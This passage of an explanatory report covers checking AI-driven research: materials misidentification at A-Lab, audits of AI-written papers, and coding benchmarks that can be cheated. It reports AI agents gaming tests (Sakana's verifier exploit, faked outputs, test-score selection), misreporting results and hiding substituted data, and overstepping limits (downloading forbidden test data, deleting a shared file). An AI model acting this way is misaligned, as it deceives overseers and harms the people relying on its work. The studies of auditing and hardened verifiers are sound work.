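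Szymanski and colleagues have a reasonable argument for their definition. The calculations can't represent disorder, so every prediction must be an ordered crystal, and other researchers who screen materials by computer follow the same convention. The definition also suits a test of whether A-Lab can work out a recipe. A-Lab had not been given earlier recipes for its targets, and by the team's count it made 36 of 57 in 17 days, which is impressive whether or not anyone else had made them before.

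The definition is much less suitable for testing the predictions, because order can change how a material conducts electricity or responds to a magnet. Leeman and colleagues reject treating the ordered and disordered versions as the same material. A battery maker who wanted the properties calculated for the ordered crystal might not get them from the disordered one.

The correction does settle whether the laboratory discovered new materials. Its supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 38 of the 42 targets it discusses as made or possibly made, including the two reworked by hand. The explanation that "novel" meant new to the platform is hard to reconcile with the original abstract, which called the results evidence for "autonomous materials discovery". The researchers also chose their targets partly because the ICSD did not contain them, which suggests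 they were looking for materials new to science.

### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

Leeman and colleagues object to looking only for confirmation, where the analyst asks whether the data fit the new compound but not what else they would fit. This strategy is weak when a known compound would fit the data almost as well. Suppose a sample of the ordered compound gives a good fit 95% of the time, and a sample of the known disordered one gives an equally good fit 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so a good fit would raise an evaluator's belief that the ordered compound was present from 20% to about 21%.

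Suppose the evaluator looks for a peak that only the ordered version should produce, and that analysts find it in 95% of ordered samples and 5% of disordered ones. If the peak is missing, the evaluator's belief that the sample is ordered falls from 20% to about 1%. Because the missing peak may be tiny and barely change the overall misfit, a program trained to reduce the misfit can get the answer wrong. Conversely, an unexplained peak from a small impurity may increase the misfit without mattering much to the conclusion.

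Some of the measurements could not have distinguished the ordered and disordered versions. For MgV4Cu3O14, a compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the main sign of order is a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°. Another target contained tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost identically because they have almost the same number of electrons. Better analysis of the same patterns would not help much in such cases. Chemists would need a wider scan or a different measurement, such as neutron diffraction.

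X-rays also give only indirect evidence of which elements are in the crystal. The predicted pattern for a phosphate of calcium and nickel is almost identical to that of a known phosphate with nickel alone, so the pattern can't show whether any calcium got in. Leeman and colleagues want separate measurements of composition, which several chemical societies require for new materials. The corrected paper relies mainly on X-rays and says future laboratories would benefit from adding techniques such as electron microscopy.

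### What the loop adds to the problem

A mistaken identification might spoil one result in an ordinary laboratory, but in A-Lab it can also end the search for a working recipe, because the lab stops once the software reports enough of the target. If the software wrongly reported success for 5% of recipes and its mistakes were independent, a target that A-Lab never made would have a 26% chance of at least one false success in six attempts. Szymanski and colleagues published the number of recipes, so they didn't hide this selection, but a reader who looked only at the final list of compounds would miss it. The errors about atomic order are worse in one way, because a program that can't distinguish ordered from disordered structures will make the same mistake every time.

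A-Lab also stores the reactions it observes and uses them to decide which recipes to skip. These include reactions recorded as producing Ba2ZrSnO6 and the potassium manganese oxide KMn3O6. Leeman and colleagues dispute both identifications. If they are right, A-Lab has been choosing experiments partly on the basis of misidentified products.

### What it would take to catch the errors

Judging by results alone works badly here if the evaluator has only a list of 41 names. It works much better if the evaluator also has the X-ray plots and structure files, which Szymanski and colleagues published. Leeman and colleagues found most of the errors in those files without visiting the laboratory or seeing the raw data. But publishing the files was not enough. *Nature*'s original reviewers presumably had access to much the same material, and the paper still appeared with its claim of novelty. Finding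 the errors required someone who knew which peaks should appear and spent the time to check 43 patterns.

The main drawback of checking is the time it takes. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still have to verify and interpret the results. Leeman and colleagues point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if it has to wait for human analysts.

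Software could take over part of the checking. For every claimed success, the laboratory could publish two fits, one with the target and one with the best combination of known compounds, including disordered ones, and mark any peak that would distinguish them. A program can run the second fit with little effort, and a chemist could concentrate on the samples where the two fits are close. Unlike AI systems that do all their research on a computer, A-Lab produces actual powder. If it keeps the samples, another laboratory can measure the hardest cases again with a different instrument.

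## AI-written research papers, checked with and without their logs

Some AI systems, which researchers call AI scientists, use language models to propose a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, and write up the results. They do all their research on a computer and leave only a paper, some code and, if somebody kept them, logs of what they did.

AI-written papers can pass peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how the developers of The AI Scientist submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the workshop accepted it. The developers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

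Reviewers usually judge the finished paper, sometimes with its code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much reviewers might miss. They looked for four faults in the work of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and then measured how often an AI auditor found such faults with and without the logs and code.

### An invented task

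Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. A model learns from the training set, its developers compare versions of it on the validation set, and they use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well it will do on new data. A benchmark is a dataset that many researchers use to compare their methods.

The four faults all make a method look better than it is. A system could choose easy benchmarks, let information from the test set into training (data leakage), report only the most flattering measure of success (metric misuse), or run many experiments and report the one with the best test score (post-hoc selection, a form of hidden selection).

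Luo and colleagues invented a task for the systems. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, a red fourth shape and an even number of squares. The AI scientist has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

Language models are trained on much of the internet, so on a well-known dataset a system might succeed from memory, or choose the dataset because it is popular. Luo and colleagues prevented both by inventing a task that had never appeared online. Because they had invented it, they also knew how hard each dataset was and the best score to expect from a method that didn't cheat.

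### What the two systems did

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, and shuffled their order in every run. They asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list. A system choosing at random would pick the first four about once in 4,845 runs. Because the order was random, this didn't favour easy datasets, but it was a poor way to choose.

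The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, but only when it could see the best earlier score on each one. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 18.0% of its choices without those scores and 47.1% with them. These figures cover only the roughly one-third of its research plans that named any datasets. A reader of one finished paper would see four datasets and could not detect this preference.

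To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues reversed the labels on 20% or 30% of the test examples. Even a program that knew the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, and a higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. They found no peeking at test data in 40 runs. But six runs scored above the limit, three of them at 100%, because the systems had used only part of the data or made up their own.

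A seventh run also used made-up data, but its score of 66% looked unremarkable because it was below the 70% limit. Agent Laboratory's papers disclosed neither of its two substitutions, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes failed to disclose substitutions too. Even the 100% scores would have been harder for an ordinary reviewer to recognize as a problem than for Luo and colleagues, because the reviewer would not have known the limit.

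To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, including some it had devised itself. The researchers found that the systems chose measures arbitrarily, but found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

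### Swapping the test scores

Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which to pursue or report. If that step has access to test scores, it may pick experiments that did well on the test set by luck.

Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and found five experiments in each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment got the worst test score, and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. Each figure below comes from 200 trials.

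| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

When the experiment that did worst in training had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time. This is strong evidence that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't show how much they inflate published results, because experiments rarely do so badly in training and so well on the test.

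A more typical case would be ten programs that are all really 70% accurate, each tested on 1,000 examples. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 72% on average. Machine-learning papers often claim improvements of about two points. The paper would report the 72% score accurately, but a reader would need the logs to see the other nine scores.

### The audit

Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the task description, the paper and a list of signs to look for, and gave a yes or no verdict on each project. In a second round it also received the logs and code.

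Accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right. Guessing would score 50%, since half the projects were faulty. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged projects that were faulty, with recall, the share of faulty projects that the auditor flagged. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect auditor scores 1.

| Fault | Accuracy (F1), paper alone | Accuracy (F1), with logs and code | Faulty projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
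|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% (0.61) | 72.5% (0.76) | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% (0.46) | 80.0% (0.81) | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% (0.45) | 73.5% (0.74) | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% (0.41) | 70.0% (0.69) | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% (0.48) | 74.0% (0.75) | 78% | 30% |

An auditor that flagged every project would get an F1 score of 0.67 here without reading anything, so 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the logs and code helped.

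Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of faulty projects and 44% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. With the logs and code, the ratio rose to 2.6. Suppose a journal received 1,000 papers, of which 200 had a fault. With the logs and code, the auditor would catch about 157 of the faulty papers but would also flag 240 sound ones, so about 60% of its flags would be false. About 7% of the papers it cleared would be faulty, compared with 20% of all papers before the check. The auditor could help an editor decide which papers to examine closely, but its flags would be a bad basis for rejecting papers.

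The comparison may exaggerate the value of logs for some faults. Neither system had leaked test data, so Luo and colleagues added the leakage by changing the code and editing the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, nobody could have found the leak in them, while the logs were certain to contain evidence of it. Real leakage often produces a suspiciously high score, which a reader of the paper might notice, and real logs may be incomplete.

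Other details could have made the auditor look worse than it was. The published prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about data leakage, which is a different fault. If the auditor received that wording, it might partly explain why it did worst on post-hoc selection. Some false alarms may also have been real problems that nobody had labelled. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), some of the 20 flags that an AI auditor raised on supposedly correct scientific code pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions.

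### Stronger auditors and better records

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 50 claims from a report by their own AI scientist. They had altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 when it had the AI scientist's records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

This auditor's task was easier than the one in the earlier audit. It had to find claims that contradicted the record, which didn't require judging whether the research method was sound, so an accurate report of a badly designed experiment would have passed.

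The same auditor did less well with records from two other systems, partly because their evidence was harder to find. In one case, a report gave a coverage figure of 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In another case, a report dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across the logs of separate experiments. A rule that requires logs could therefore achieve little if authors are allowed to submit thousands of disorganised files.

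Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and code, and only one of their 21 findings matched an error the researchers had inserted. The other four also had the records and an AI assistant that could search them, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the records from that of the assistant. But the group without them did so badly that publishing code alone is unlikely to be enough for people to find a paper's errors.

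The most useful result may be an unplanned discovery by an audit agent, which found while examining an earlier run that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark despite instructions not to. Queen and colleagues returned to a saved state from before the download, tightened the system's restrictions and ran the rest again. They also excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. Luo and colleagues could not have seen this behaviour, because their invented task had no answers online. Their finding that the 2025 systems did not peek at test data therefore offers little reassurance about research on public benchmarks.

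*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours at a cost of about $1,120 each. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code, logs and raw outputs wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers and recorded integrity problems in 39 of the 140 (28%). Reviewers formally flagged fabricated results in 16 reviews, and in 20 they flagged methods or comparisons that the system had described but not carried out.

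Tang and colleagues say reviewers who saw only the text would have missed such errors. That is plausible, but no group of reviewers worked from the text alone, so the study doesn't measure the difference the logs made. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the study. Reviewers with access to the logs still disagreed. One reviewer found integrity problems in the files underlying a paper about language models, but the paper still received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance.

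### Who writes the log

The word "log" covers two kinds of record. The harness, which is the software that runs an AI agent and carries out its commands, can record each command and result automatically. The agent can also write its own account of what it did. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), for example, the researchers told the agent to write a session log and to include only actions it had taken.

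AI agents' accounts of their own work can leave out a great deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final summaries with automatic records of 5,851 working sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in 11, and someone reading only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the record. Much of this is harmless, since a summary doesn't need to list all 60 or so actions in an average session. It's more worrying that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

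*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that misreported its own result. The agent wrote that removing half the connections from a small neural network had cut the network's energy use to about 596 picojoules, but its results file gave 1,191.4, the same as before the removal. It had apparently halved the number while writing because it assumed that half the connections would need half the energy. An auditor with the results file could catch this quickly, but one with only the agent's account of its work would probably find the same false figure in both the paper and the account.

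Automatic recording avoids this problem. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), the harness records everything the model receives, every command it issues and every change to its files, and the agent has no access to the recorder. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps its own records instead, but it may only add to them, and it stores a digital fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint can show that a file has changed since the agent listed it, but not whether the contents were true in the first place.

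Even when the agent cannot control the recorder, the researcher who submits the paper usually can. The researcher could run the whole system 20 times and submit only the best run, with complete and accurate logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, notes that such records make auditing easier but are not guaranteed to describe what actually ran. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records, which would reveal later changes but not runs that the researcher never submitted.

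A journal could guard against this by asking researchers to register each run in advance with an outside service, much like the master schedule for rat studies. The language model's supplier also has billing records, and researchers would struggle to explain a bill for 20 times the computing shown in the submitted logs.

### What journals and conferences ask for

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper by an AI scientist. Most rules so far require much less. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to state whether they used AI for tasks such as designing experiments or interpreting results, but not to submit logs. The *Call For Papers* (2026) for CAISc, the online Conference for AI Scientists, required checklists on what the AI did and where people intervened. The proposal for AutoResearch's *Workshop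 on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists* (2026) comes closest to the recommendation, since it would require AI-led papers to include a reproducible transcript with logs, code and prompts.

Authors write their own disclosures and have a reason to keep them short. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that every AI reviewer it tested marked a paper down for disclosing that an AI had done all the work. Compliance is also uneven. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Some of the other authors may not have used AI, so not every missing disclosure is a violation.

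The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, have already asked some authors for records of their process, though to check who wrote the papers. They allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They rejected 178 submissions, mostly on the evidence of detection software, and requested a version history for 123 more to show that people had developed the content. The chairs expect such records to become normal. A version history can help establish authorship, but it provides very little evidence of whether the experiments were sound.

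Some faults are visible in the paper itself, and checking for them takes little effort. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) searched the web for every reference in 253 AI-led papers and found at least one suspect reference in 142 of them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv may suspend authors for a year over evidence such as invented references. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes software that detects AI-fabricated tables from the paper alone, though it does less well on tables from AI models it was not trained on. These checks are designed to detect invented material, so they would not catch a real test score that was selected as the best of ten.

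Requiring logs would also have drawbacks. Logs can contain private data or unpublished ideas, and somebody has to read them or pay for a program to do it. Authors who do their research by hand could reasonably ask why AI users should face a stricter rule. One answer is that a person who runs ten experiments and reports one can answer a reviewer's questions about the other nine, but someone who submits an AI scientist's paper may know no more about the unreported experiments than the reviewer does.

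For some papers, a journal could check some results without reading the logs. It could keep a fresh set of test examples and run the submitted program on them once. A score inflated by leakage or by picking the best of ten results would tend to fall, and a program that scored 100% on data the system had made up would probably do much worse. This check works only when a paper's main claim is a score and new test data are available, and it would not show that the system had picked the easiest benchmarks.

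## Code that passes its tests without doing the job

Evaluators of AI-written code rely mostly on automatic tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. These tests take few resources to run and apply the same standard to every entrant. But they check only results, so code can pass without doing what its users wanted. Sometimes it passes by exploiting a flaw in the test. In other cases it passes legitimately, but the test leaves out things that users need.

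### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

AI models run on graphics chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on such a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels make a model cheaper to train and run. Most developers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a software library. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that had also worked on The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster kernels. Clark explains in *Import AI 401* that the system translated PyTorch code into CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips, improved the result by a process modelled on evolution, and then combined the improved versions.

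Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Its technical report, with Robert Tjarko Lange as corresponding author, called the published kernels a "verified" dataset. Outsiders who ran the kernels could not reproduce the speed-ups, and they found that one example was slower than the code it was supposed to replace. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". This flaw in the test program let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

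A verifier is a program that decides whether a submitted output passes. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured check without doing the intended task, and it doesn't require intent to deceive. A search that keeps the fastest kernels will favour one that skips the calculation, because it finishes sooner. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the verifier and the search tries 5,000 candidates. The chance that at least one exploits the flaw is over 99%, and that candidate will probably top the ranking.

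Some warning signs were visible in the results. Specialists have spent years tuning the most common PyTorch operations, so a hundredfold gain should have looked suspicious. A chip's maximum speed also limits the possible gain. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives the example of multiplying two tables of 4,096 rows and columns on an Nvidia H100. This takes about 137 billion calculations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so no kernel that does them all can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, such a kernel could be at most about 1.4 times as fast, and an evaluator could reject a claim of 100 times without reading any code.

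The limit rules out only impossible claims. PyTorch runs some sequences of operations inefficiently, so a large gain can be real. In this example, cheating code reported to be 1.3 times as fast would look plausible.

### How KernelBench tightened its checks

Sakana had evaluated its system on KernelBench, a set of test problems maintained by Stanford researchers. The researchers added the speed limit as a guideline in version 0.1. They also made many of the problems larger, because some had finished in a few millionths of a second, so most of the measured time was the delay in starting the kernel. One simple operation now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

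Some KernelBench problems could be passed without reading the input. When METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, re-evaluated the benchmark, it used quality filters to remove 43 tasks. One kind took the average of a set of numbers after an operation that always makes them add up to 1. The answer depends only on how many numbers there are, so a kernel could ignore their values and return a constant. The Stanford researchers repaired most such tasks and replaced the rest. They also added a tool for drawing test inputs from a wider range of distributions, but the standard tests still use a bell curve by default.

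Even with these changes, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends inspecting any high-scoring output, because new exploits keep appearing after old ones are fixed. Sakana responded with a tougher benchmark of its own. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* describes how Sakana varies the test conditions and uses language models to filter out incorrect kernels before running them on a chip.

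### How common weak verifiers are

KernelBench's flaws were not unusual. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent does a job by typing commands into a computer. They told three leading models to pass each task's verifier without doing the task, and did not let them see the verifier's code. A language model then read the record of every run that passed and separated the cheats from the real solutions.

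The models managed to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms. One task was to set up a virtual screen that could display three resolutions. One agent instead replaced the program that reports the available resolutions with a fake that printed the three expected answers.

These agents were told to cheat, so the 16% measures how many verifiers have holes, not how often agents exploit them. The true share of weak verifiers is probably higher, since a stronger model might find holes that these three missed. On a leaderboard, a model that could honestly solve half the tasks and cheated on every hackable task it couldn't solve would score about 58% instead of 50%.

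### A loop that repairs the tests

Zhong and colleagues also built a system that uses three AI agents to repair verifiers. It is the best argument here that evaluators can make outcome checks much harder to cheat. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. When it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to block that trick. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the system reaches a round limit.

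The weak hacker is more useful because it can read the verifier's code, which the agents under test cannot, and because the fixers share their repairs. A defence developed on one task can therefore protect others that use the same testing software. The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers then tested the repaired verifiers against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
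|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published tricks | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result is impressive, and the repaired verifier also blocked every attack by Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in all 49 attacks it made without hints, so its true success rate is probably below about 6%.

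The 98% in the last row needed an extra step, though. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with one fixed correct answer. That answer didn't use a standard method of loading custom kernels, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the method. The final verifier rejected every honest attempt along with every attack. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of its defences, after which the verifier accepted the honest solutions and still rejected every attack.

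On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of 77 tasks, the loop helped less. Before the repairs, an honest attempt was about 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unhinted attack, and afterwards it was about 3.9 times as likely. A pass became better evidence of honest work, but the verifiers also rejected more honest attempts. In one task about a faulty statistical program, the fixer added a check that blocked agents from faking success but also rejected some legitimate changes to the method.

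One of the tasks required an agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody could recover it. In the test environment, the result looked the same as an ordinary deletion, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and no check of the final state could have distinguished the two. An evaluator would have to read the commands the agent used, or rebuild the environment so that the difference showed.

The loop also can't stop a developer from cheating. Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer who controls the software around the agent can slip the agent the answers, and no change to the verifier would prevent that.

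### How often current models cheat

An evaluator also needs to know how often agents exploit weak tests when nobody tells them to. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan counts it as cheating if an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

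OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A test that measured only free space would have passed.

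Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the low rates more credible. But the rates cover only 25 scenarios, and behaviour can change with the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six frontier models in which agents were told that their work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheats gave little protection, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A low rate for one agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a team.

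Cheating can also distort capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the full records of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a set of cybersecurity exercises. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In many of the other passes, the models looked up published solutions. The strictest warning in the study cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating.

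The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also looks for cheating by having another language model read the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. Most published rates are probably lower bounds too, since an unrecognised cheat is counted as an honest run.

### Honest code that maintainers would reject

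A test with no exploitable holes can still omit most of what users want. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The AI agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before a person fixed it. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the benchmark's tests. The benchmark then runs tests that the original code failed and, to check that the patch breaks nothing, tests that the original code passed.

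In real projects, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its patches passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of them and judged that none was ready to merge.

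Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do the main job correctly. The researchers estimated that passing patches would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch. So the agent had done useful work, but less than a pass suggests. Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

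METR fixed both weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches to SWE-bench Verified problems and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their predecessors, so their judgement is an imperfect verifier too.

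METR adjusted for this by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the code or failed to fix the original problem.

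METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI models. But the models were at a disadvantage in having only one attempt, since a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure today's models.

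### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

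The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to audit. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated with some confidence.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

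A patch that a model remembers may be good code, but it is poor evidence of how the model would do on a new problem. As with the kernels, a score can be too high to trust. A model that solved every sound problem and failed the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memory.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Many of the tests are again too strict, but human reviewers found that for 9.4% of the tasks the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. People wrote most of these tests to check one particular change in one project, and benchmark designers later reused them to judge any possible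 solution.

### What FrontierCode grades instead

FrontierCode, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in June 2026, comes closer to a maintainer's decision because its central question is whether the maintainer would merge the patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, which cover matters such as style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour.

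Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has stricter criteria and larger tasks. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on projects they maintain. Some criteria are blocking, so a patch that fails one scores zero. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. An ordinary test for the reported bug would pass a patch that fixed only that one.

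| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These scores average the weighted criteria each patch meets, rather than counting the patches a maintainer would merge, so the share of patches that clear every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the average score and could be much higher. The table also shows how much a ranking depends on what the evaluator checks. The models are within about 10 points of one another on the older version but about 28 points apart on the newer one.

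Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards. The bigger drawback is the amount of skilled work required. At 40 hours a task, a hundred tasks would take 4,000 hours, and their value would fall if the answers leaked into training data. The developers also found that existing human solutions were often not good enough to use as a standard. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally adopted.

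### When better tests are enough

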